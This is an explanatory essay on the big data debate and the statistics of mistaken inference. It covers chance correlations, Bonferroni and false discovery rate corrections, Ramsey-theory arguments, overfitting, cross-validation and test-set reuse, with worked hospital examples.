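# Mistaken inference from big data and the case for caution in algorithmic prediction

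## What was claimed for big data, and who objected

Big data refers to data sets that have a very large number of cases, recorded attributes or both, and that analysts usually search for patterns automatically. The phrase became fashionable between about 2008 and 2014, when web searches, card payments and mobile phones had begun to produce records of people's daily activities that were cheap to collect. Some writers at the time claimed that such records made sampling, theory and the search for causes unnecessary. Statisticians, computer scientists and journalists replied that large data sets are still subject to the old errors and also introduce new ones. The argument has continued since the phrase went out of fashion, because hospitals, courts, welfare agencies, schools and employers now use the same methods to score people.

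Size alone is a poor definition of big data. In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, boyd and Crawford (2012) pointed out that all the Twitter messages on a topic take up far less space than a census, which nobody used to call big data. They saw the novelty in the capacity to search, combine and cross-reference large data sets. They also included "mythology" as part of big data, meaning the belief that large data sets offer a higher form of knowledge, "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy".

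### A table of people

One table with invented figures is enough to follow most of the argument. Suppose a hospital group keeps a record of its patients, with a row for each person and a column for each attribute.

| Person | Age | Weight (kg) | Clinic visits last year | Heart attack in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 88 | 9 | yes |
| B | 34 | 62 | 1 | no |
| C | 58 | 95 | 4 | no |
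| D | 66 | 79 | 7 | yes |
| E | 63 | 84 | 6 | not yet known |

Age, weight and clinic visits are features, which are recorded attributes used to make a prediction. The last column, the target, records the outcome the hospital wants to predict. A model is a rule that turns the features in a row into a prediction of the target. It might multiply age, weight and visits each by a fixed number and add up the results. Training means choosing those numbers. A computer tries many settings on the rows whose outcome the hospital already knows and keeps the setting with the smallest error. The hospital can then apply the rule to person E.

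Training uses correlation, the tendency of two columns of data to vary together. If 3 in 100 patients with more than five clinic visits later have a heart attack, compared with 1 in 100 of the others, then visits correlate with heart attacks and help predict them, whether or not the visits cause them.

The hospital probably logged the visits to send bills. That makes them found data, a by-product of some other activity rather than data collected to answer the question at hand. The journalist Tim Harford popularised the term in a long critical article, *Big Data* (2014), which was about data of this kind, "the digital exhaust of web searches, credit card payments and mobiles". Found data are cheap to collect for their size and can arrive in real time. They are also a patchwork, because people recorded the various columns for different purposes.

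### Four claims

Harford identified four claims made by big data enthusiasts: that data analysis produces uncannily accurate results; that it can take in every case, so sampling is obsolete; that correlation tells us what we need to know, so worrying about causes is out of date; and that with enough data nobody needs scientific or statistical models. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, seemed for a few winters to confirm all four.

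The boldest claim was that enough data makes theory unnecessary. Its best-known statement is *The End of Theory*, an essay by the editor in chief of *Wired* (Anderson, 2008), who wrote that "Correlation is enough" and that "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." One of Anderson's examples was Google, which ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links, with no view about why one page was better than another. Another was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air and discovered thousands of species of bacteria, but could report almost nothing about them except that their sequences matched none on file. Anderson concluded that the routine of hypothesis, model and test "is becoming obsolete". The bacteria are an odd choice of evidence for this, because a biologist needs a theory of how sequences differ within and between species to count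 an unfamiliar sequence as a new species.

Anderson also credited Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, with the maxim "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig denied this in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, writing, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." By Norvig's account, *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked about a similar line before publication and Norvig had sent them a correction, but the magazine printed a version that contradicted it. Norvig's point had been that a computer can often learn a model from data faster than a person can derive one by thought. When the two met later that summer, Anderson reportedly explained, "I was going for a reaction."

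Norvig replied that predicting from data still requires assumptions. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses, one can predict about an even chance of heads on the next toss, but only by assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the toss does not depend on, say, the price of gold. A spelling corrector built from data likewise assumes that small spelling errors are more likely than large ones. In both cases, someone chooses the form of the rule before the data supply the numbers. Norvig thought Anderson had noticed something real, since abundant data allow more complex models than a person could write down. Three days after Anderson's essay appeared, Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008) called it a new low point for *Wired*.

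In *The Rise of Big Data* (2013), Kenneth Cukier, data editor of *The Economist*, and Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a more careful case than other enthusiasts. Their argument for complete coverage had merit. A random sample of several hundred voters predicts a state election well enough, but it may contain only a couple of single, university-educated Asian American women under 30, too few to tell how that group will vote. Collecting data on everybody, or "n = all", removes this difficulty. They accepted that data on this scale would be messy and thought the trade worth making. In their example, IBM had used millions of pages of careful parliamentary records for translation, and Google did better with billions of pages of uneven quality.

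They wrote, "Big data helps answer what, not why, and often that's good enough." The delivery company UPS, for example, puts sensors on its vehicles and looks for patterns of heat and vibration that have preceded breakdowns. The sensors do not reveal why a part is failing, but UPS can still replace it before the van breaks down. This seems reasonable, and a fair criticism of big data has to allow for it.

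The favourite story about big data's uncanny accuracy concerned the American retailer Target, which sent a teenage girl coupons for baby clothes before her father knew that she was pregnant. Harford retold it but added an objection from Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who had built similar systems for retailers, that nobody tells stories about the women who received the coupons and were not pregnant.

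### Where the critics placed the fault

The main critics each objected to a different part of the work, and for boyd and Crawford it was interpretation. They argued that the results depend on human judgment, because somebody decides which attributes to record, which messages to discard in "cleaning" and what the remaining data mean. They also warned that millions of records may not be random or representative, and that huge data sets encourage people to see patterns where there are none. They cited David Leinweber's demonstration of a strong but meaningless correlation between an American stock index and butter production in Bangladesh.

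Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, complained of "too many variables, but too little data per variable" in a February 2013 *Wired* piece adapted from the book *Antifragile*. A table with 100 columns, one for each variable, has 4,950 pairs of columns that might correlate by chance, and a table with 200 columns has 19,900. The opportunities for a false finding therefore grow faster than the number of columns.

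Harford was more concerned with who is missing from the rows. Fung told him that "N = All is often an assumption rather than a fact about the data." The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a problem that remains even if the assumption holds. A commenter on his blog had suggested that big data often removes the sampling problem by removing the need to sample. Gelman replied in *big data needs big model* (2014) that this is fine if you have all the data, but a person who has all the data for 2013 usually wants to predict 2014. The hospital has the same problem with person E, because even if it had every patient on file, it would have no row from next year.

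In April 2014 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both of New York University, published *Eight (No, Nine!) Problems with Big Data* in the *New York Times*. Besides false positives and the gap between correlation and cause, they raised problems that other critics had mostly passed over, including that people can game a system once they know how it works and that data-driven methods do best with common things and poorly with rare ones. They judged even the celebrated successes, Flu Trends included, to be "small potatoes" compared with antibiotics or the automobile.

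Brookings' *TechTank Response to Problems with Big Data* objected that nearly everything in their catalogue was a generic problem of statistical analysis. It argued that any test yields some false positives, any method does better with more observations, and an analyst who mistakes noise for a trend is "a craftsman blaming their tool". Most of this is correct. The reply also conceded that big data cannot replace scientific inquiry, but added that its writers knew of nobody who wanted to drop such inquiry. Anderson had called for something very like that six years before, seriously or not. The Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter had already given Harford a better response to the Brookings argument. He said that small-data problems also occur in big data, and "They get worse." Whether they do differs from one problem to the next, and has to be settled by arithmetic and evidence.

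Michael I. Jordan, a professor at Berkeley, is one of the most respected researchers in machine learning (the training of models on data). In an October 2014 interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), he argued that a table with very many columns allows more hypotheses than its rows can support. His distinctive complaint was that much of the machine-learning literature gave predictions without error bars, which show how far wrong a figure may be. He compared this to building thousands of bridges without any science, some of which would stand and some fall, without the builders knowing beforehand which.

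The interview is now cited about as often for the dispute that followed as for its content. The headline included the words "delusions" and "boondoggles", and the opening paragraph described Jordan as expecting "catastrophes of analysis comparable to a national epidemic of collapsing bridges". Jordan protested on a Berkeley laboratory's blog, where he invited readers to guess the content of the interview from the title and first paragraph, then read it and compare. Bob, a contributor to Gelman's blog, wrote a post treating the affair as another case of inaccurate journalism. Lee Gomes, the interviewer, replied in a comment under that post. According to Gomes, the conversation was on tape, and Jordan had seen and approved everything except the headline, which an editor wrote, and the opening paragraph, which Gomes wrote. Jordan did not dispute the body of the text, and Gomes quoted him as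 granting that the core of the article was "actually me in my own words".

Both men have a point. Jordan did bring up falling bridges himself, and he made some gloomy remarks about a coming backlash. But his warning in the interview was about what happens if people ignore error bars, noise and how the data were sampled, and he predicted that they would then "occasionally" make disastrous decisions. The opening paragraph turned this conditional warning into something close to a forecast. Jordan also said of data analysis that "it's real, and it's needed", which readers would not expect from the headline. The body of the interview is a more reliable guide to his views than the headline or opening paragraph.

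Like Jordan, other critics saw value in big data. Taleb allowed that it may bring more information, along with more false information. Marcus and Davis wrote that it was here to stay, "as it should be". Harford thought that nobody doubted the new data sets would prove valuable, and quoted Spiegelhalter's description of Google Translate, a system with no preprogrammed grammar, as "an amazing achievement". These critics rejected the use of size as a substitute for design, which means deciding whom to record, what to measure and what to compare with the question in mind. They were closer to the more careful enthusiasts than the titles suggest, since Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger also wrote that "We still need statistics".

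### When the row is a person

UPS wastes the price of a part if it replaces a sound one, and Target wastes some paper if it sends baby coupons to the wrong customer, though the campaign may still be profitable. Each firm pays for its own mistaken predictions and can set the losses against its gains. But when a model helps decide who gets extra medical care, which defendants wait for trial at home, whose benefits an agency investigates, which pupils a school singles out or which applicants an employer interviews, mistakes can harm the people the predictions are about. A defendant whom a court wrongly holds doesn't benefit from the court's predictions being accurate on average, and may never have the chance to show that the one about them was wrong.

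Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger admired a New York City project that used data to prioritise complaints about overcrowded buildings. The city received 25,000 such complaints a year and had 200 inspectors. Analysts in the mayor's office combined records from 19 agencies on 900,000 buildings, looked for correlations with past fires, and used the results to decide which complaints were urgent. The share of visits on which inspectors ordered people out of the building rose from 13 per cent to 70 per cent. That is an impressive gain, but it measures orders rather than fires prevented, and it does not show what inspectors would have found in the buildings they now reached late or never. Much of the system's appeal is that the predictions were used to decide where to send inspectors, who still looked at the building before ordering anyone to leave. Acting on a score without such a check needs a stronger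 justification.

Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger saw the danger as clearly as their critics did. They noted that the US Department of Homeland Security had begun a project in 2007 to identify potential terrorists from vital signs and body language, and that several American police forces were using software to predict where crimes would occur. They expected such systems to move on from places to named individuals. They imagined social workers who could predict with 95 per cent accuracy which girls would become pregnant or which boys would drop out of school. The social workers would be tempted to intervene, but even an offer of help might stigmatise the child, and so penalise the child for something he or she had not done. They also recalled that American commanders in Vietnam had relied on counts of enemy dead, which were often inaccurate and a poor measure of success.

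Most of these arguments mix three questions. Suppose a hospital's computer finds that patients who pay by cheque have more heart attacks. The first question is whether the pattern is real, or whether a search through thousands of columns was bound to turn up something like it by chance. The second is whether it will hold at other times and in other places. Cheque-payers may simply be older, and the pattern may vanish when the hospital stops taking cheques, or may never have existed in the next town. The third is whether the pattern justifies doing anything to a particular patient who pays by cheque, such as offering a scan or charging a higher premium. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. More records help a great deal in ruling out chance, but much less in showing that the pattern will last if they all come from the same hospital in the same years. What the hospital may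 do to a patient on the basis of a score also depends on what the action would achieve and how a mistake would harm that patient.

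## Chance correlations in large data sets

A chance correlation is an association that appears in a data set by luck and is absent from the process that produced the data. Jordan expected big data to produce a great many of them. The argument he gave Gomes was brief, and it separates into four steps:

1. The more attributes a data set records, the more hypotheses people test on it.
2. A false hypothesis always has some chance of passing a test.
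3. The number of hypotheses grows faster than the power of the data to tell true ones from false ones.
4. Therefore many of the hypotheses that pass will be false.

Jordan justified the third step by saying that analysts test combinations of columns as well as single ones. They might ask whether people who live in Beijing, cycle to work, do a certain job and are a certain age tend to develop a disease. Twenty yes/no columns form just over a million different sets, and each extra column doubles that number.

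The conclusion also depends on an assumption that Jordan left unstated, that the number of true hypotheses grows more slowly than the number of false ones. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of true hypotheses and passes 5 per cent of false ones. If analysts try 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, 80 true and 45 false ones pass, so about a third of the findings are wrong. If they try 100,000 and still only 100 are true, 80 true and 4,995 false ones pass, so 98 per cent of the findings are wrong. The assumption is plausible for columns that a billing department happened to keep, but less so for columns that a cardiologist chose because they might matter.

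### More rows and more columns

A table of 1,000 people and 200 columns of random numbers illustrates Taleb's complaint about too many variables. The table has 19,900 pairs of columns. Each pair has a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no linear association. In a sample of 1,000, the coefficient of two unrelated columns typically differs from zero by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Under the customary 5 per cent significance test, a correlation counts as significant if unrelated columns would produce one that large in fewer than 5 per cent of samples, which here means a coefficient above 0.062 or below −0.062. Five per cent of 19,900 is 995, so the analyst should expect about 995 "significant" correlations even though all the columns are unrelated.

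If the analyst collects data on 100 times as many people, about 995 pairs still pass, because the test passes 5 per cent of unrelated pairs at any sample size. But the cut-off drops to 0.0062, and nobody is likely to rely much on a correlation that small. The largest chance correlation in the table, typically about 0.13 with 1,000 people, falls to about 0.013. If the analyst instead keeps the 1,000 people and collects 100 times as many columns, there are almost 200 million pairs. About 10 million of them pass, and the largest chance correlation rises to about 0.19.

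The largest chance correlation therefore shrinks as rows are added and grows as columns are added, though it grows less than the number of pairs suggests. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) reports simulations of tables with 60 rows and 800 unrelated columns. In such a table, the best of the other 799 columns will usually correlate with the first at about 0.4, which is high enough to be taken seriously as a finding in many fields. The simulations also cover weighted combinations of several irrelevant columns, which can correlate with the first even more strongly. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) studies the distribution of the maximum chance correlation. Researchers can use this distribution to set a fairer standard, under which a discovery should beat the best result that an equally wide search would find in noise.

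Adding rows to a table, such as more patients, reduces the role of noise when all of them are used to test the same hypothesis. Taleb (2013) wrote in *The Noise Bottleneck or How Noise Explodes Faster than Data* that an "increase in sample size magnifies the role of noise (or luck)", but his example involves selecting news. A news site has room for fewer than 100 items while millions of events happen every day, so the few that appear become less typical as the number of events grows. The extra events are comparable to columns because they are extra candidates for selection.

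*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* points out that a large enough sample will make any tiny, irrelevant effect statistically significant. With a million rows, a correlation of about 0.002 is significant at the 5 per cent level, but it accounts for only four millionths of the variation in a column. Such an association may be real and still be useless to a hospital. Analysts of data sets with many rows therefore have to consider the size of an effect as well as its significance.

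### Correcting for the number of tests

One standard remedy for the 995 false findings, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 19,900 pairs, each test must then pass at a level of 0.0000025, and with 1,000 rows a correlation has to exceed about 0.15. If each test has at most a 0.05/19,900 chance of a false positive, these chances add up to at most 5 per cent, so the chance of even one false positive is no higher than that, however the tests depend on one another. Jordan meant this kind of guarantee when he spoke of controlling "familywise errors".

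False discovery rate control allows some false findings but limits their share. In the usual procedure, due to Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, the analyst computes a p-value for each pair, which is the probability that unrelated columns would give a correlation at least as large. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/19,900, the second with 0.05 × 2/19,900, and so on. The analyst then accepts every pair up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its limit. If the tests are independent, or depend on one another in certain ways, at most 5 per cent of the accepted correlations are false on average.

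To see what each rule costs, suppose that the 200 columns really come in 100 couples, each with a true correlation of 0.14, and that all the other 19,800 pairs are unrelated. With 1,000 rows, the expected results are roughly these:

| Rule | Correlation needed | True pairs found, of 100 | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent test, uncorrected | 0.06 | 99 | 990 |
| Bonferroni | 0.15 | 40 | 0.05 |
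| False discovery rate of 5 per cent | 0.12 | 77 | 4 |

The best rule depends on how the findings will be used. A laboratory that will follow up each finding with an experiment can tolerate four false leads among 81, and would lose a good deal by missing 60 true ones. Fields that announce discoveries tend to be stricter. According to *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value*, geneticists use a significance level of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the Bonferroni threshold for a million tests, and physicists require 3 × 10⁻⁷ before they announce a new particle.

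These methods weaken Jordan's third step considerably. The cut-off rises very slowly with the number of tests. With 1,000 rows, a Bonferroni correction sets it at a correlation of 0.15 for 19,900 hypotheses and a little under 0.24 for a trillion. The number of combinations may grow exponentially with the number of columns, but the number of rows needed to detect an effect of a given size grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so roughly in proportion to the number of columns. Such an effect therefore remains detectable in a table that gains people as fast as it gains attributes, but not in the kind Jordan described, with a few thousand people and millions of attributes.

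Jordan acknowledged that many ideas for controlling such errors had emerged over the previous 30 years, but said that researchers had not studied how to compute many of them at scale. He expected that work to take decades. He also said that some fraction of the hypotheses from a data analysis would be useful, but "You just won't know which fraction." False discovery rate control provides an estimate of the fraction but does not identify which findings are false.

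Neither correction can repair data that misrepresent people, or remove a hidden common cause. Both also require an accurate count of the tests, including those that found nothing. A welfare agency, for example, might check 5,000 features of its claimants against past fraud. Even if none of the features is related to fraud, about 250 will pass an uncorrected 5 per cent test. If investigators treat each one as a warning sign, claimants will come under suspicion because they share a meaningless trait with people who committed fraud. A model that gives every feature a small weight does less harm of this kind, since no single trait decides the case, but the meaningless weights still raise some people's scores and lower others'.

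### Can some combination predict perfectly?

Jordan also made a stronger claim to Gomes, that in any database, someone who searched through enough combinations of columns would find one that matched any outcome "perfectly" by luck. Whether this is true depends on what he would count as a combination.

A column of random yes/no entries matches one person's outcome half the time, so it matches the outcomes of n people with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For 20 people that is about one in a million, so a table with a million such columns would contain about one that predicts all 20 outcomes. For 1,000 people the table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ columns, a number with 302 digits. Even an analyst who could try 10⁸² independent random rules, roughly the number of hydrogen atoms in the observable universe, could expect a perfect match for only about 272 people, far fewer than the few thousand people in Jordan's example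 of a classical database.

Combining columns makes it easy to find a rule that fits the data by chance. A table with 1,000 yes/no columns has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets of columns, so trying one random-looking rule for each set would be about enough to find one that fits 1,000 people. If the analyst may use any rule at all, 30 random columns are enough. Thirty yes/no answers can form more than a billion patterns, and the chance that at least two of 1,000 people share a pattern is about 1 in 2,000. The analyst can then list the patterns of everyone who had a heart attack and predict a heart attack for exactly those patterns. The simple weighted sums that many models use can also fit random data. With 1,000 people and 1,000 adjustable weights, there are as many unknowns as equations, so the sum can usually reproduce every outcome exactly.

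So Jordan was right about unrestricted combinations, even with 30 columns, which is small by the standards of big data. But a list of the patterns of people already on file is no use for making predictions about a new patient. Fitting accidents in the training data in this way is called overfitting. Practical methods guard against it by limiting the rules a model may use, penalising large weights, and checking the result on cases kept out of training, known as held-out data. We therefore can't treat perfect prediction on the training data as evidence without knowing how many rules the search could have chosen from.

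### Patterns that size alone guarantees

Jordan's argument concerns what chance will probably produce. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, the mathematicians Calude and Longo (2016) went further and tried to prove that a large enough data set must contain regularities, whatever it describes, and that most correlations are therefore worthless. They were arguing against Anderson's claim that correlation makes theory unnecessary. Much of their proof relies on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order becomes unavoidable.

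In the binary string 01100110, no digit appears three times at equal spacing. Adding a 0 to the end puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, while adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 binary strings of length nine contain some digit three times at equal spacing. Van der Waerden's theorem generalises this. For any number of symbols and any number of repetitions, there is a length beyond which every string contains that many copies of some symbol at equal spacing. An analyst who finds an event recurring at regular intervals in a long record may therefore mistake the pattern for a law, when the length of the record alone was enough to produce it.

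The second example is a party of six people, where any two have either met before or are strangers. There must be three who have all met one another or three who are all strangers. One guest, Anna, must either have met at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. Suppose she has met three. If any two of them have met each other, those two and Anna have all met. If no two have, the three are all strangers. The same reasoning applies, with the relations swapped, if Anna is a stranger to three. The result can fail with five guests, for example if they sit at a round table and each has met only the two neighbours. Ramsey's theorem extends the result to larger groups, to more than two kinds of relation, and to relations among three or more items at a time. Calude and Longo treat the items as database entries and the relation as any criterion, sensible or not, by which an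 analyst might call entries correlated.

In the last step of their argument, Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious "if it appears in a 'randomly' generated database", and they define a random string as one that no program can compress. Most strings are random in this sense. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten digits. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in large databases are spurious.

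The theorems are correct, but they matter much less for actual data than this conclusion suggests, partly because they require so many items. Longo concedes in a later essay, *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), that the required number is "truly 'huge'". A lower bound from Paul Erdős shows that even the world's population is too small to guarantee a group of 66 people who have all met each other or are all strangers. In 1,132 coin tosses, the theorem for strings guarantees six equally spaced copies of one symbol, but chance will usually produce fourteen or more. Analysts of real data will find chance patterns long before those that Ramsey theory makes unavoidable, so the arithmetic of multiple tests is the more useful warning.

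Olivier (2020), in *Digital Forensics and the Big Data Deluge*, missed this difficulty when applying the theorem to evidence in court. In one example, an investigator searches the log of a computer process with five possible states for one state recurring 100 times at equal intervals. Olivier assumed that big data logs would be long enough to guarantee such a pattern, but a counting argument shows that logs of more than 10³⁵ entries can still lack it. A machine writing a billion entries a second would need more than a hundred million times the age of the universe to produce a log that long.

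It also matters whether the analyst chooses the pattern before or after looking at the data. Van der Waerden's theorem guarantees that some symbol will recur at some regular spacing, but it doesn't specify which symbol, where, or at what spacing. It is therefore no objection to a hospital's test of whether clinic visits predict heart attacks, if the hospital chose that question beforehand. The theorem is a problem only for open-ended searches, which are what Anderson recommended. Olivier's better example of the danger is the case of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman sentenced to life imprisonment after two of her baby sons died. The courts had accepted seven resemblances between the deaths, among them that the boys were 11 and 8 weeks old and that she found both at about half past nine in the evening. But any two deaths in one family will have some features in common if people look for them afterwards.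 The judges in her second appeal examined each of the seven resemblances and rejected them all, and she left prison in 2003.

A more serious weakness is that the count of random strings gives every possible database equal weight, whereas real databases have structure. In hospital records, for example, a patient's weight this year is close to the same patient's weight last year, and older patients tend to visit more often. Calude and Longo's own illustration is evidence of such structure. They cite a test in which a good compression program reduced files to about 86 per cent of their length on average, and then calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits would have less than one chance in 10⁸² of shrinking that much. If real files were typical of all possible strings, the files in the test would almost certainly not have shrunk that much on average. The proof also counts databases, while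 the conclusion is about correlations, and a database with structure may contain many real correlations.

Their definition of "spurious" is also too broad. With enormous luck, coin tosses could produce any finite table, including an accurate record of smokers and lung cancer. If a correlation is spurious whenever a random database could contain it, then every correlation is spurious, and the word no longer separates bad findings from good ones. If it is spurious only when random databases commonly contain it, the definition amounts to an ordinary significance test, and their proof does not show that most correlations fail one.

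Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, put the idea to more practical use by measuring how much pattern is unavoidable. In a large party, at least about a quarter of all trios must consist of three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers, as Goodman proved in 1959. Only an excess over that quarter can be informative. Pawliuk and Waddell compared how the 435 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 16 occasions in 1984, and linked two members if they had differed on no more than a chosen number of votes. With a limit of five votes, 59 per cent of trios were uniform, meaning that all three members were linked to one another or none were, against an unavoidable 24.8 per cent. But an excess can also arise by chance. If a generous limit links 90 per cent of all pairs, 73 per cent of trios will be uniform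 even if the links are random. Pawliuk and Waddell also calculated the proportion expected at random, and they described an excess over the minimum only as "potentially meaningful".

Other writers made the theorem sound stronger than it is. Sauro Succi and Peter Coveney, in *Big Data: the End of the Scientific Method?*, credited Calude and Longo with proving that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as data sets grow. The proof contains no count of true correlations, so it cannot yield such a ratio. Calude and Longo's own conclusion was more modest than their abstract might suggest. They did not mean to criticise data science as such and acknowledged many successful uses of it. They held, reasonably and in terms one can accept without Ramsey theory, that science can be "enriched by computer mining in immense databases, but not replaced by it".

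### When software chooses the analysis

A count of tests should include the different ways of analysing each relation, as well as the number of columns. An analyst testing whether frequent clinic visits predict heart attacks must decide how many visits count as frequent, which patients to leave out, how to fill in missing weights, which years to use and which other features to adjust for. With four options for each of these five decisions, there are 1,024 possible analyses. Even 20 independent analyses of a relation that does not exist have a 64 per cent chance of yielding at least one result that passes the 5 per cent test. The 1,024 analyses are not independent, because they use many of the same patients, so their combined risk is lower than the formula for independent tests would give, but it can still be far above 5 per cent. Adding or dropping other variables can even turn a positive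 estimate into a negative one, which is the problem that *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) is named after.

A person might work through a dozen of these versions in a month and forget half of them. Software can run all 1,024 in minutes and report the most striking result, which makes a false finding much more likely if readers see only that result. Software can also keep a complete log, which lets an analyst apply a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 tests. The correction will be stricter than necessary because the analyses are so similar, but it still keeps the chance of any false positive at or below the chosen level.

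A log of the analyses that were run is not enough to correct for chance findings if the software chooses each step based on earlier results. With ten successive yes/no choices, it runs only ten analyses, but different data could have led it to any of 1,024 final analyses. Correcting for ten tests would be too lenient, because chance patterns in the data could determine which path the software followed. The analyst has to correct for all 1,024 possible endings or test the final result on new cases that did not influence the choices.

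## What a test on new cases shows

Machine learning researchers have a good reply to the argument about chance correlations. Analysts may search as widely as they like, without counting the hypotheses they try, provided the result then passes a test on cases that played no part in the search. There is no reason for a pattern that arose by luck in one group of patients to recur in another, so a rule built on it will do no better there than guessing.

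The list of patterns in 30 random columns is an extreme case of overfitting. It is right about all 1,000 patients on file, but almost no new patient will match a pattern on it, so it will predict "no heart attack" for almost everyone. If 2 in 100 patients have heart attacks, its predictions will still be about 98 per cent accurate. An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, a simple prediction rule to compare the model with.

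To detect overfitting, the hospital can set aside a random fifth of its patients before training (the held-out data, or test set) and score the finished model on them. If the hospital has few patients, it can hardly spare a fifth of them from training, and the score depends heavily on which patients land in the test set. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) advises against a single split for small data sets. The usual alternative is cross-validation, in which the hospital divides its patients into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. The average of the ten scores estimates how well the training procedure works.

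If the hospital also uses those scores to choose among many versions of the model, the chosen version's score will be too good. Nested cross-validation avoids this by separating the choice from the scoring. The hospital runs a second cross-validation within each set of nine parts to choose a version, then uses the tenth part only to score that version. With 1,000 versions and ten parts at both levels, this takes about 100,000 rounds of training.

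### How far the score can be from the truth

A model's true error rate is the share of all future cases it would get wrong, and its measured error rate is the share it gets wrong among n test cases. Suppose the analyst fixed the model before seeing those cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, from which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the standard guarantee for one model, the chance that the two rates differ by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For k models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 2ke^(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for t gives

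t = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

So with probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured error rates lie within t of the true ones. This is the Bonferroni argument again, applied to models instead of pairs of columns. For δ = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are:

| Models fixed in advance | 200 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.9 | 3.0 |

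The number of models tried has little effect on the margin, which depends only on the logarithm of that number. With 10,000 test cases, going from a thousand models to a million widens the margin by only 0.7 percentage points. The number of test cases matters much more. A hospital that tries a thousand models on 200 test cases cannot tell a good model from a mediocre one.

The formula also underestimates how many models a test set can evaluate. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers, has a usual test set of 50,000 pictures. For a margin of one percentage point, the formula allows about 550 models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with an exact calculation for models that are about 76 per cent accurate, which allowed 257,397 models.

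All these figures are valid only if the test cases are independent of one another and come from the same population as the cases on which the hospital will use the model. Two hundred scans of 20 patients are not 200 independent cases. A third condition, which analysts break most often, is that nothing about the test cases influenced the models.

### Choosing the winner, and using the test again

If 1,000 models that guess by tossing a coin are tested on 200 patients, half of whom have the outcome, the best model will typically score about 61 per cent. With 10,000 patients, the best score would be only about 51.6 per cent. The highest score tends to overstate the winning model's ability because the model was selected partly by luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of held-out cases and report its score on another.

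Reusing a test set does more damage if each new model depends on earlier scores. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, so an analyst who tests k models in turn could see any of (n + 1)^(k−1) sequences of scores before choosing the last model. As with the software that chose its own analyses, the correction has to cover every possible sequence. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is 2 points for 100 models fixed in advance and about 21 points for 100 models chosen one after another based on earlier scores.

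In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this danger in a simulation. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random yes/no label. Their simulated analyst kept the columns that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose up to 500 of the strongest, and combined them by vote into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out cases, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. If the analyst had fixed that classifier before using the held-out cases, the chance of such an error would have been less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁶.

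They limited what the analyst learns from the held-out data. A program compares a model's average score on the training cases with its average score on the held-out cases. If the two roughly agree, the program returns only the training score. If not, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it stops returning scores after a set number of such disagreements. In the simulation this prevented the false 63 per cent, and in a second run the analyst could still find real patterns.

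Real contests show much less of this kind of overfitting than the worst case would. The website Kaggle hosts prediction contests. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set during the contest, and Kaggle uses another part to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the best entries, the possible effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, three were clear exceptions. One had a public test set of 90 cases, another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and in the third the two parts of the test set were not comparable.

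One reason is that people tend to enter similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that any two were typically both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of pictures, against the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes had been independent. Testing many near-copies of a model is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing the same number of very different models.

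This is reassuring if the test set is large, but medical data sets are often closer to the exceptions. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* describes two contests. In one, which offered €10,000 in incentives for diagnosing autism from brain images, the entrants overfitted the public data. The other, on schizophrenia, had a test set of 120.

### Leakage

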